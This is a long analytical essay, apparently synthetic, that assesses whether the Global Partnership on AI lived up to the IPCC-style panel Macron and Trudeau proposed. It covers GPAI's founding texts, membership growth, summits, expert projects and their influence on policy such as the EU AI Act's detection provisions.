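# The Global Partnership on AI measured against the international panel that Macron and Trudeau proposed

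## What Macron and Trudeau proposed, and what was launched in 2020

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international body in which governments and outside experts work on the responsible development and use of AI. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it on 15 June 2020. In July 2024 it merged with the AI policy work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich countries that had hosted GPAI's secretariat from the start.

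GPAI grew out of a June 2018 proposal by Emmanuel Macron, the president of France, and Justin Trudeau, then prime minister of Canada, for an international study group on AI. Their governments soon named it the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI), but no body ever operated under that name. Macron spoke of the panel as an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, while the two governments' written versions were more modest and changed over time. Whether GPAI lived up to the proposal therefore depends a good deal on which version it is measured against.

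### The climate panel as a model

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988. Its official task, as quoted in Hicks and Ward (2013), is to assess for governments what is known from science and economics about human-induced climate change, "on a comprehensive, objective, open and transparent basis". The panel does no research of its own. Scientists volunteer as authors, evaluate the thousands of papers published each year and put their drafts through several stages of review, according to *About IPCC* by Bulgaria's Ministry of Environment and Water. The resulting report, called a scientific assessment, weighs existing research and states what is known and how certain it is.

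Governments nonetheless run the IPCC. Representatives of its member countries (194 in 2010) meet in plenary as its main decision-making body and approve the summaries of its reports (IPCC, 2010). In a statement on its procedures from the same month, the IPCC (2010) gave its goal as providing information that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". So the model that Macron had in mind has nearly universal membership, is not independent of states, and has the narrow job of laying out options for others to choose from.

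### The founding texts

On 7 June 2018, just before a G7 summit in Quebec, Trudeau and Macron announced the plan. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, signed by the ministers Navdeep Bains of Canada and Frédérique Vidal of France, called for a study group that could become "a global point of reference" for understanding and sharing research results on AI. The group would include government experts and recognised experts from science, industry and civil society. The statement did not name the IPCC, but it called for the group to analyse "scientific, technical and socioeconomic information", which is almost exactly the IPCC's own wording. It also said that the group "must be able to work independently".

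Macron made the comparison openly five months later at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting held in Paris that year. In *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, Macron (2018) promised to lead a project to create "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC for artificial intelligence". He wanted it to have a wide scope, with support from the OECD on innovation and from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, on ethics.

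In December 2018 Canada brought about 150 people to Montreal for the G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Trudeau presented the panel there with Bains and Mounir Mahjoubi, the French minister for digital affairs, according to the Canadian government release *Le premier ministre annonce un investissement dans l'intelligence artificielle*. Chivot reported that week, in *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI” Will Only Set Back...*, that France was pitching the panel to the other countries as "an IPCC of AI".

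The mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada published for the occasion does not mention the IPCC. It also replaces the promise of independence made six months earlier with a promise that the panel will "produce reports and assessments, at the request of its members". The purpose of that analysis is "to guide AI policy development and the responsible adoption of AI", which is closer to advice than the IPCC allows itself to get. The two governments also gave the panel a very broad remit, covering scientific advances, economic transformation, human rights, society, geopolitics and cultural diversity.

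The last of the founding texts, the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is a draft for prospective members to discuss. Bains and Cédric O, Mahjoubi's successor, made it public on 16 May 2019. Participants would commit to making the panel a global point of reference and to "convening international artificial intelligence initiatives". They would also accept ten shared values, including human rights, sustainable development, open and transparent AI systems, narrower digital divides and scientific collaboration. A review of the whole arrangement was due within three years of the launch. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) lists Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the EU, but not the United States, as having expressed interest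 by then.

Four aims run through these texts:

1. To be a global point of reference on AI research. The phrase recurs from the 2018 statement to the 2019 declaration. GPAI meets this aim to the extent that people, including people outside its member countries, turn to its work to find out what the research shows.
2. To guide policy through reports and assessments. This comes from the mandate, and it takes more than publishing: governments have to want the analysis and then use it.
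3. To convene and coordinate international work on AI. The mandate's terms are to "identify gaps, maximise coordination, and facilitate international collaboration", drawing on what the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN already do.
4. To bring scientists, industry, civil society and governments together on a basis of human rights. This is partly a matter of who is in the room and partly of what they have signed up to.

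### How the yardstick changes the verdict

Suppose several member governments ask for a report on algorithms in hiring, the experts deliver it on time, and a labour ministry uses it to write guidance. The report would be a complete success under the mandate of December 2018 but would count for little by the IPCC's standards, because a commissioned study of one problem is not a comprehensive assessment of a literature, and any recommendations in it would break the IPCC's rule against prescribing policy.

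In August 2019, the *Nature* editorial *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019) called for a group "shielded from undue influence". By that standard, who had picked the hiring report's topic would be an awkward question. The demand went beyond the mandate and is also hard to reconcile with the IPCC, where governments make the decisions. Bains and Vidal had already promised independent work in June 2018, but the mandate left that promise out.

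Some people thought from the beginning that the comparison with climate was a mistake. Chivot, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the IPCC works because climate science has "an objective truth" to find, whereas a panel cannot settle ethical questions or decide how much economic disruption a country should accept in return for technical progress. This argument is right about the ethics but less convincing about the rest of the mandate. How AI changes employment and what a given system can do are empirical questions with research to review, and the IPCC itself covers options for adaptation and mitigation without choosing among them.

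IPAI's first aim, to be a global point of reference, was also in tension with its fourth, which had participants promote democratic institutions, a free press and the free market. China could hardly have signed that, and a panel without one of the two largest AI powers is at a disadvantage as a global reference. The fourth aim, taken seriously, therefore limited how fully IPAI could achieve the first. The IPCC never faced this problem because its members belong to two UN bodies open to nearly every state, whatever its form of government.

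It is fairest to judge GPAI first by what the two governments wrote, because that is what they asked other countries to join. The IPCC comparison is still worth using as a second measure, because a head of state made it in public and France used it to recruit members.

### The American objection and the change of name

Canada and France planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019. They proposed it there, and the United States was the only G7 member that did not agree to it.

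The United States was willing to endorse international texts on AI, and in May 2019 it joined 41 other countries in adopting the OECD AI Principles, a set of non-binding standards for trustworthy AI. An OECD official said in National Observer's *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (2019) that the Americans wanted to keep some control over international agreements on technology and worried that Europe was becoming the world's rule-setter. The United States objected to the Franco-Canadian panel on similar grounds. The Trump administration argued that too much focus on regulation would hamper American innovation, according to an Associated Press story published by WIC News as *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020). Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020) reported that the administration also feared a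 conflict with the OECD's framework.

In the last week of May 2020 the administration reversed itself. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, gave China as the reason. He told Bloomberg that its government had "twisted AI" in ways that conflicted with American values, and he likened the new partnership to earlier American efforts to limit Chinese suppliers in 5G networks. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020) also framed GPAI as a project of democracies facing authoritarian regimes. The 2018 mandate does not describe the panel as a counterweight to anyone.

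Kratsios also credited a year of negotiation and changes to the group's scope. He told the Associated Press that the American side had worked hard to establish that "it would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". By his account, the United States had compromised no more than the plan's backers had.

By then the panel had a new name, and one explanation for it has become part of the usual account of GPAI. Andrew Wyckoff, who directed the OECD's work on science, technology and innovation during the negotiations, wrote in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) that American membership led to the change, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. He was well placed to know, but he is the only source for the claim, and the Associated Press and Bloomberg stories from May 2020 do not mention climate among the American reasons.

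The order of events does not quite fit Wyckoff's explanation either. *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création* (2019), a release by Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada dated 6 September, already uses the name Global Partnership, in French, and gives the old one as a former name. That was less than two weeks after Biarritz and more than eight months before the United States joined, so American membership cannot have caused the change, though the hope of winning it may have. Wyckoff also puts Canada's G7 presidency in 2017 and France's in 2018, each a year early, as the OECD (2020) account of GPAI's origins shows. His explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. One small point in its favour is that the old French name, *Groupe international d'experts en intelligence artificielle*, closely resembled the IPCC's French name, *Groupe d'experts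 intergouvernemental sur l'évolution du climat*, while the new one did not.

Macron announced in October 2019, also before the American decision, that the OECD would house the secretariat, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. This partly addressed the worry about a rival to the OECD's framework, and Wyckoff writes that Washington supported the choice for the sake of close coordination.

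### The launch of June 2020

GPAI's founders were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union; more countries joined later. In their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they pledged to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" by supporting research and applied activities. Experts would form four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, and would look early on at how AI could help with COVID-19. UNESCO, which Macron had wanted to handle the ethics, has no part in the statement.

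The structure was elaborate for so small a body. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) sets it out:

- A Council of ministers or their deputies held the final say.
- A Steering Committee of five government representatives and six others turned the Council's directions into work plans.
- The secretariat at the OECD served both of these bodies.
- The Multistakeholder Experts Group brought together 100 to 150 people from research, industry, civil society, trade unions and government. They sat as individuals and gave six to eight hours a month without pay.
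- Two nationally funded centres, one in Montreal and one in Paris, supported the experts and their working groups.

The best-known recruit was Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer from Montreal, who co-chaired the group on responsible AI. Science|Business reported hopes that his presence would give the partnership immediate credibility.

The fullest account of the mission is in GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), a revision that the Council approved in Tokyo in November 2022. It is good evidence of where the mission had settled by then, and weaker evidence of what the founders had agreed in 2020. Set beside the mandate of December 2018, it looks like this:

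| Clause | Mandate, December 2018 | Terms of reference, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Support and guide the responsible adoption of AI, grounded in human rights | Same core wording, with gender equality and environmental benefit added |
| Reference role | A global point of reference for research results | No such phrase in the mission statement |
| Policy | Analysis to guide AI policy development | Projects that help inform members' policy-making, but no development of "high-level AI norms or policy" |
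| Products | Reports and assessments at members' request | Applied projects in line with members' priorities, yielding reports, tools and datasets |
| Coordination | Identify gaps, maximise coordination, facilitate collaboration | Same wording |
| Participants | Scientists, industry, civil society, international organisations, governments | The same, plus trade unions |
| Scope | Six broad perspectives, geopolitics among them | The application of AI; no work on national defence |

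The coordinating role and the mixed membership barely changed. The ambition to guide policy was reduced to informing it, with an exclusion that matches what Kratsios said he had negotiated for; experts and governments would later disagree about what remained. The reference role also became much narrower, because the 2021 text limits GPAI to acting as a "global reference point for specific AI issues".

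One change brought GPAI closer to the IPCC. In both the 2021 and the 2022 texts, GPAI undertakes to assess information on AI's impacts on a comprehensive, objective, open and transparent basis, and to consider "options for adaptation and mitigation". The IPCC's principles (IPCC, 2013) give it the same role for climate change. Nothing in the 2018 mandate was so close to the IPCC's wording. Even if Washington did insist on dropping the name, GPAI still used the climate panel's vocabulary in its own documents.

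GPAI borrowed only vocabulary from the IPCC. IPCC authors are also volunteers, but their only job is to review what others have published. GPAI assigned the assessment of AI's impacts to the same part-time working groups that were to run its applied projects.

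## Global reach: the summits and the members

The third founding aim was to convene and coordinate international work on AI, which requires a body that countries want to join and other forums take notice of. GPAI held a summit in each of its first four years, where ministers met and experts presented their work.

### Four summits

Montreal hosted the first summit on 3 and 4 December 2020, online because of the pandemic. More than 200 experts took part but only 14 ministerial-level participants, from nine countries, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Canada concludes plenary of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2020). Trudeau and Macron both spoke. In *Remarks by President of France Emmanuel Macron* (2020), Macron no longer made the comparison with the climate panel and presented the experts' work as a way to prevent and correct harms such as mass surveillance,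 discrimination and disinformation. Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain joined, according to the Government of Poland's *Poland joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. UNESCO became an observer, a much smaller role than Macron had wanted for it in 2018. The ministers issued no declaration, and the first expert projects followed in 2021.

Canada handed the chair to France at the Paris summit on 11 November 2021. The membership list in OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)* shows six new members after Paris: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Israel and Sweden. Al-Monitor's *Israel joins international artificial intelligence group* (2021) counted five, but it also reported that GPAI had turned down four other candidates, "at least for the moment", so admission was not automatic. The summit produced no declaration. Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne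 attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021) cites, as a sign of momentum, a presentation of GPAI's draft roadmap on AI and climate change at COP26, that year's UN climate conference. One presentation is weak evidence of influence, though it did bring the experts' work to an audience well beyond GPAI's members.

Ministers adopted GPAI's first declaration in Tokyo on 22 November 2022. They welcomed Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye, restated their commitment to the OECD AI Principles and opposed "unlawful and irresponsible use" of AI (GPAI, 2022). They also hoped the revised terms of reference would bring governments and experts closer together. Japan then chaired GPAI for a year, during which it also chaired the G7. In October 2023 the G7 leaders asked their ministers to strengthen project work with GPAI and other organisations, according to the ITU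 Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2025).

No new members joined GPAI at the New Delhi summit in December 2023. *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence* (Jain, 2023) reported that the members agreed on a declaration after four hours of discussion. In the *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (GPAI, 2023), they made agriculture a new priority, backed India's plan to widen access to computing power and datasets, and promised to seek members among low- and middle-income countries. They also committed to making GPAI a "nodal initiative", or hub, for global cooperation on AI. Senegal received a seat on the Steering Committee.

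At the New Delhi summit, Japan proposed a third support centre, in Tokyo, which was in place by the next summer. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, an Indian minister of state, told reporters that a smaller group of members would spend the coming months working out guardrails for regulating AI, which the members might then discuss at a mid-term meeting. Ministers met in New Delhi again in July 2024, and GPAI (2024) published a declaration announcing the merger with the OECD's AI work, but it contains no such guardrails.

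### Where the growth came from

The membership totals below come from the official lists and declarations. They exclude the European Union, which has been a member from the start. Including it raises the first four totals to the commonly cited 15, 19, 25 and 29.

| Date | New member countries | Total countries |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020, launch | 14 founders | 14 |
| December 2020, Montreal | Brazil, Netherlands, Poland, Spain | 18 |
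| November 2021, Paris | Belgium, Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Israel, Sweden | 24 |
| November 2022, Tokyo | Argentina, Senegal, Serbia, Türkiye | 28 |
| December 2023, New Delhi | None | 28 |
| July 2024, merger | 16 OECD members | 44 |
| February 2026, New Delhi | Malta, Saudi Arabia | 46 |

GPAI's largest increase in membership came from combining its membership with the OECD's, not from new applications. Of the OECD's 38 members, 22 already belonged to GPAI in 2024. The other 16 joined when the OECD announced the combination (OECD, 2024). Thirteen of these are European (Austria, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia and Switzerland) and three are Latin American (Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica).

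Leaving aside the merger, GPAI has barely grown since the Tokyo summit. Fourteen countries joined individually between December 2020 and November 2022, and only two have done so since. The Government of Malta's *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) confirms that Malta joined by application. The Council welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia a week later, and the ministers took the two admissions as evidence of "increasing interest of countries around the world", according to the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026). Two admissions in more than three years are weak evidence of that. Neither country is low- or middle-income, so the promise of December 2023 has yet to bring in the kind of applicant it was aimed at.

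### Two meanings of "global"

A body can be global in the sense that most countries belong to it. GPAI has 46 members, about a quarter of the UN's 193, and 28 of the 46 are in Europe, not counting Türkiye. GPAI is more than twice the size of the G20 but far short of the IPCC's near-universal membership.

A smaller body could still be global in a more useful sense if it included the countries that matter most for AI and those most often left out. GPAI does well on the first group, except that China has never been a member. The United States, which is a member, has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to UN figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). China has about 15%, which is more than half of the rest.

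GPAI has a poor record of including the countries usually left out. Senegal is still the only African member. Of the world's eight most populous countries, GPAI includes India, the United States and Brazil, but not China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria or Bangladesh.

The joining conditions in the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* account for some of this. An applicant must adhere to the OECD AI Principles, have an active record on responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate experts in the subject. Accepting the non-binding principles commits a country to little, but it means endorsing a text that mostly rich countries negotiated. The demand for experts is probably a greater burden on poor countries, because countries with few AI specialists have the most to gain from a partnership that has hundreds.

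Admission has also become harder in one respect. Under the rules GPAI published in 2021, two-thirds of the Council could admit a country. Now all existing members have to agree, so any one of them, whether the United States or Malta, could block an application from China.

### A club of like-minded countries

There is a good argument for keeping GPAI selective. Renaud Vedel, who coordinated France's national AI strategy, told Al-Monitor in 2021 that the members were countries with advanced AI that believed in the OECD's values of equality and democracy. Governments that share principles can begin practical work without first negotiating whether human rights belong in it. They can also start sooner, as GPAI had working groups in 2020, whereas the UN did not hold its first AI meeting of all member states until July 2026. Some participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised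 found that UN meeting abstract and high-level, as one would expect when 193 governments have to agree.

The argument has weakened since 2021. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, has joined, so Vedel's description no longer fits the membership, and the current conditions for joining mention human rights but not democracy. Saudi Arabia's admission also makes it harder to explain China's absence by values alone. Rivalry with the United States, which joined GPAI to counter China, is probably at least as important.

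Common principles have not always made agreement easy for GPAI's members. In July 2024 their ministers reaffirmed UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. The OECD's *GPAI Council Record Summary* (2025) shows that five months later, in Belgrade, they could not even agree to mention it.

The most serious drawback of a selective club is that the countries outside it organise elsewhere. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body that China had proposed a year earlier. They included Russia, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). China's organisation began with ten times as many African countries as GPAI had gathered in six years. Two GPAI members also signed: Brazil and Serbia, which had been GPAI's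 co-chair only the year before. It is too early to know whether the new organisation will do anything useful, but its founding suggests that a selective GPAI cannot be where the whole world coordinates its work on AI, even if it is a sensible way to run joint projects.

### Who convenes whom

A group with limited membership might still bring other initiatives together, as the 2019 declaration had foreseen. In December 2023, GPAI's ministers believed it was already doing so. In their New Delhi declaration, they credited GPAI with contributing to the G7's statement on AI and to the Bletchley Declaration, but did not specify what it had contributed.

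The Bletchley Declaration came from a summit on AI safety that the United Kingdom had held at Bletchley Park six weeks earlier. That summit was the first in a series that continued in Seoul in 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each host country invites governments and asks them to endorse a text, and it can choose a new guest list and theme. The summits are not an organisation with members.

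This looser arrangement has brought in countries that GPAI could not. China, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa are among the signatories of the Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada, although the United States did not sign. A year later, China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 endorsing countries, twelve of them African. They include 44 of GPAI's 46 members (all but Argentina and Türkiye) and 46 countries outside GPAI. The trade-off for this breadth is a text full of voluntary frameworks that the signatories mostly "take note of", though GPAI's own declarations are not binding either.

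These summits have increasingly overshadowed GPAI's own meetings. Its ministers met in Paris on 9 February 2025, the day before the summit there opened. The Government of Serbia's *Djuric on visit to France* announced the meeting in advance, and Tanjug's *Begovic* (2025), an agency report from two days afterwards, confirms that it took place. More than 50 ministers attended, according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*. France had invited 20 states besides the 44 member countries, and the UN, UNESCO, the African Union and the International Labour Organization sent representatives. Macron and Trudeau presented the conclusions together with the head of the OECD. This was probably the closest GPAI has come to the global gathering its founders intended, though many countries were already sending delegations to Paris for the summit.

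The regular summit of 2025 is harder to trace. Slovakia planned to host it in Bratislava on 25 and 26 November, with a meeting of the GPAI Council and a "Bratislava Declaration", according to the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025). Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, described the events in the city on those days as a "High-Level Summit on AI" and two events on education, and did not mention GPAI. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* contains no Bratislava text, and the summary of the GPAI Council's meeting the following February still referred to the Belgrade declaration of 2024 as the guide for GPAI's work. Ministers met in 2025, but the Council session planned for that year seems either not to have taken place or to have become a smaller event.

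That next Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, "on the margins of the AI Impact Summit", as the OECD put it, and a day after the summit's declaration. Singapore and South Korea chaired the meeting. Meeting alongside a summit is practical because ministers who are already there are more likely to attend a second meeting than to make another trip. It also makes the partnership, which was founded to convene international AI initiatives, dependent on one of them to bring its own ministers together.

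The UN has since gone further than either. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the first international forum on AI to seat all 193 member states, alongside companies, researchers and civil society. It received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked help building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Several people in their discussion saw Geneva as poorer countries' first real opportunity to influence global AI governance. GPAI had promised something similar in New Delhi in 2023, but it had few such countries among its members and could hardly have provided it.

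GPAI is more permanent than the Dialogue, whose current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. GPAI has a secretariat and a working body that meets twice a year. It could therefore connect the other forums, but there is little sign that they use it that way. The briefing that Tanner and colleagues prepared on the summer of 2026 has sections on the G7, the UN, the International Telecommunication Union, the Shanghai meetings and an American initiative on supply chains. It has none on GPAI, although Wyckoff, the former OECD director, is one of its authors. The omission is understandable, because the briefing covers that summer's summits and GPAI's ministers had met in February, but it would be more surprising if GPAI were the hub that its ministers described in 2023.

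## Guiding policy: what the experts produced and who used it

GPAI's experts could influence other forums through their work, even if those forums did not treat GPAI as their hub. Two of GPAI's founding aims, to be a global point of reference on AI research and to guide policy through reports and assessments, depended on this influence.

### Four working groups

By November 2023 the Multistakeholder Experts Group had 150 members. According to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report 2023* (2023), 56% of them came from science, 21% from industry and 8% from civil society, and the rest from international organisations, governments and trade unions. They worked in four groups on projects that the Council had approved. The experts' annual report for 2022, also published by GPAI, describes what each group had made by then:

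- The responsible AI group had 64 experts and worked on climate change, social media, pandemics and the discovery of new drugs.
- The data governance group, with 43 people including observers, reviewed the design of data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people it concerns. It also wrote guides to "data justice" with 12 partner organisations from low- and middle-income countries.
- The future of work group sent students to interview companies and collected 140 examples of AI in the workplace. It also drew up ten principles for fair work.
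- The innovation and commercialisation group, with 42 experts, built a web portal to help small firms adopt AI and wrote a primer on intellectual property. More than half of its experts in 2023 came from industry, according to GPAI (2025).

The experts delivered 18 projects in 2023. In its *Activity Report*, CEIMIA, the Montreal centre that supported the first two groups, counted 50 finished products from 28 projects by March 2024. That total includes some of CEIMIA's own projects outside GPAI.

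### Assessments, recommendations and tools

Most of these products were policy recommendations, which might advise a labour ministry to require audits of hiring software, or practical tools, which might help an employer carry out such an audit. Few were scientific assessments like the IPCC's.

CEIMIA classed 34 of its 50 products as applied. The groups came closest to scientific assessment in reviews of narrow subjects, including one on the state of the art in data trusts, an annotated literature review on data justice, and a joint report with the OECD on the environmental effects of AI computing. The 140 workplace examples were new evidence, but a government cannot learn from a collection of cases how AI is affecting employment overall. None of the projects in the 2022 report was designed to review the research on a question that broad.

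ChatGPT's release in November 2022 created an obvious need for such a review. American officials asked the experts for a quick analysis of generative AI, and in May 2023 the experts held an online "town hall" with member governments. Governments wanted to know which risks existing rules failed to cover, whether large language models needed broader requirements, and who should be liable when something went wrong. The experts gave presentations, took questions and later answered more questions briefly. This was reasonable at short notice, but it did not produce an assessment that people outside the meeting could consult. A few days later, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and also asked GPAI for practical projects.

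The recommendations were often vague. In 2022 the experts addressed 12 to governments, and in ten of them they asked governments to "consider" something. In one, they suggested that members consider the merits of either a formal framework for regulating AI or guidelines for industry. A government facing that choice would have learned little from being told that both options existed. By then the EU had been negotiating its AI Act, a comprehensive law on AI, for more than a year and a half.

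The tools did have some users. France, Germany, Poland and Singapore tested the portal for small firms. Singapore also contributed C$1.5 million to a demonstration of privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without exposing it. The United Kingdom put about C$5.4 million into work on data justice, data trusts and data for reaching net zero emissions. Both governments presumably wanted the projects they paid for, but their funding does not show that any policy changed as a result.

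GPAI's reporting makes it difficult to check whether anyone used the experts' work. The 2022 report defines a project's impact as what it has "achieved and delivered", together with its contribution to GPAI's priorities and to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so a report could have an impact even if nobody used it.

### The detection proposal and the EU AI Act

The best candidate for real influence on policy came from a project on social media. The team had earlier asked platforms to study whether their recommendation systems pushed users towards terrorist content. In July 2023 it turned to generative AI. In *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) proposed that the law should require developers of any new, state-of-the-art foundation model (a large general model, like those behind ChatGPT) to demonstrate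 a reliable way of detecting its output before releasing it. Developers would also have to offer the public a tool for checking whether the model had produced all or part of a text or image. The team argued that this was technically feasible.

In November 2023 Inma Martinez, who chaired the experts group, wrote that some of its work had been presented to the US Congress and the European Commission and "incorporated into Executive Orders and AI directives". She listed detection among the year's proposals but did not say which ideas had gone into which laws. Negotiators did not agree on the AI Act until December, after she wrote this.

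Article 50(2) of the Act resembles the proposal. It requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The experts published their report while the EU institutions were negotiating the final text, so the proposal could have influenced it.

But European lawmakers could have arrived at Article 50(2) without reading anything from GPAI, because others had the same idea. China had required companies to mark AI-generated media since January 2023. The European Parliament had voted in June, a month before the report, to make generative systems disclose that their content came from AI. In July seven American companies promised the White House that they would develop ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks (hidden signals in the content).

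The Act also leaves out the most distinctive parts of the proposal. A developer does not have to prove that detection works before releasing a model, and the marking only has to be reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The article has no provision for a public tool for checking content. If Knott's team influenced the lawmakers, it more likely did so by adding support for an idea already under discussion than by supplying the text.

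The case for influence is better when it comes to how the EU is putting the article into practice. The code of practice adopted in June 2026 is voluntary and tells providers how they can meet the duties in Article 50. Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content* says those duties were to apply from 2 August. The code calls for at least two layers of marking and, for most kinds of content, detection tools that are free and open to the public, much as the 2023 report did. The title page of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) names Dino Pedreschi, who co-led GPAI's detection project, as a vice-chair of one of the two groups that drafted it. This links the two texts directly, but only through one person, and Pedreschi, a professor at the University of Pisa, might well have been chosen without GPAI.

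In Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026), Paul Friedl argues that people who want to deceive can remove the marks or use systems that never add them, and that a detector becomes easier to evade the more widely it is available. This applies to both the 2023 proposal and the code, since both rely on public detectors. Marking would still help identify the large amount of synthetic content that nobody is trying to disguise.

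GPAI had no official view on any of this, and it published the report with a notice that the contents reflected the personal opinions of the experts involved and not necessarily those of GPAI or its members. The report has the best claim of any GPAI work to have guided policy, but it proposed a principle for legislation eight months after GPAI's revised terms of reference had ruled out developing high-level AI policy.

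### The drug discovery project

The responsible AI group's work on drug discovery dealt with a problem at least as serious. Companies have little incentive to develop some badly needed medicines, including new antibiotics, and AI could reduce the cost. In 2021 the experts published recommendations on how governments could support open research in this area. In 2022 they campaigned to get the recommendations adopted and outlined an international initiative to bring AI expertise to antibiotic and drug research.

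At the end of 2022, the experts were still planning to seek funding and feedback from members' health officials. A year later, the project was missing from GPAI's list of health projects and its 2024 plan. Neither annual report names a government that acted on the recommendations. A ministry may have used them quietly, but the experts were keen to report successes and would probably have mentioned it.

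The difference from the detection proposal probably lies in what each required of governments. Knott and his colleagues wanted legislators to add one duty to laws they were already writing, and companies would bear most of the cost. The drug project needed several governments to agree on a new international programme and pay for it, because GPAI had no money of its own to start one.

### Wyckoff's criticism

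In a September 2024 article for Brookings, Andrew Wyckoff blamed GPAI's problems mainly on confusion about its mission. Experts joined believing they would recommend policy and take part in international policymaking. But the United States and some large European countries had insisted from the start that this was a job for officials, working through bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission. They wanted GPAI to supply technical tools for carrying out policy. According to Wyckoff, the confusion frustrated experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs", which made GPAI less visible.

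Wyckoff was not a neutral observer, because until July 2023 he ran the OECD directorate responsible for AI policy, whose work overlapped with GPAI's. When he writes that the OECD "filled the vacuum" with a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and work on tracking AI incidents, he is comparing GPAI unfavourably with his own former department. He also presents the merger with the OECD as the remedy.

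The experts' reports nevertheless support much of what he says about the mission. In the foreword to the 2022 report, Joanna Shields, then chair of the experts group, wrote that GPAI's role was to "set the standards for using this rapidly-developing technology". Michael Kratsios, the American official who had negotiated his country's entry, had said in 2020 that it would not set standards. Martinez, who succeeded Shields, wanted GPAI to provide "real solutions for real problems beyond policy". Two successive chairs described the job so differently that ordinary members of the working groups were unlikely to be sure what it was.

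Macron had encouraged the more ambitious view. At the Paris summit in 2021 he told the experts that heads of state were counting on them and that "it will then be up to us to decide on collective rules". An expert could reasonably have taken this to mean that governments would base rules on GPAI's findings.

Wyckoff's account of the outputs is less convincing. "Dearth" is a strong word for dozens of reports and tools, several of which governments helped pay for. And if governments wanted practical tools, and most of what the Montreal centre supported was practical, the misunderstanding he describes about policy advice cannot fully explain why so little of it was taken up.

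Part of the answer may be that governments did not much want the tools either. In 2022 and 2023 the experts appealed to members to "adopt" projects by joining them or paying to expand them. In September 2023 experts and officials met in Montreal to design new projects. The organisers cancelled the session on climate change because too few people were interested, although members had made climate one of their four priorities for GPAI.

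CEIMIA's account of the same years is much more positive. It says it met or exceeded all its targets and worked with 23 governments. Its report dates from the year before Wyckoff's article, so it is not a reply to it. Many of the targets measured activity, such as partnerships, conferences and social media posts, and a centre could meet those without changing any government's policy.

### The second search for an IPCC for AI

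In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that the world needed a body for AI similar to the IPCC, which would include scientists, technology companies and independent experts. The EU had been a member of GPAI for more than three years by then, and GPAI already included all three groups.

Her speech suggests a simple argument about GPAI's standing:

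1. If GPAI had become the recognised reference on AI research, leaders would not have gone looking for another IPCC for AI.
2. From 2023 onwards, they did.
3. Therefore GPAI had not become the recognised reference.

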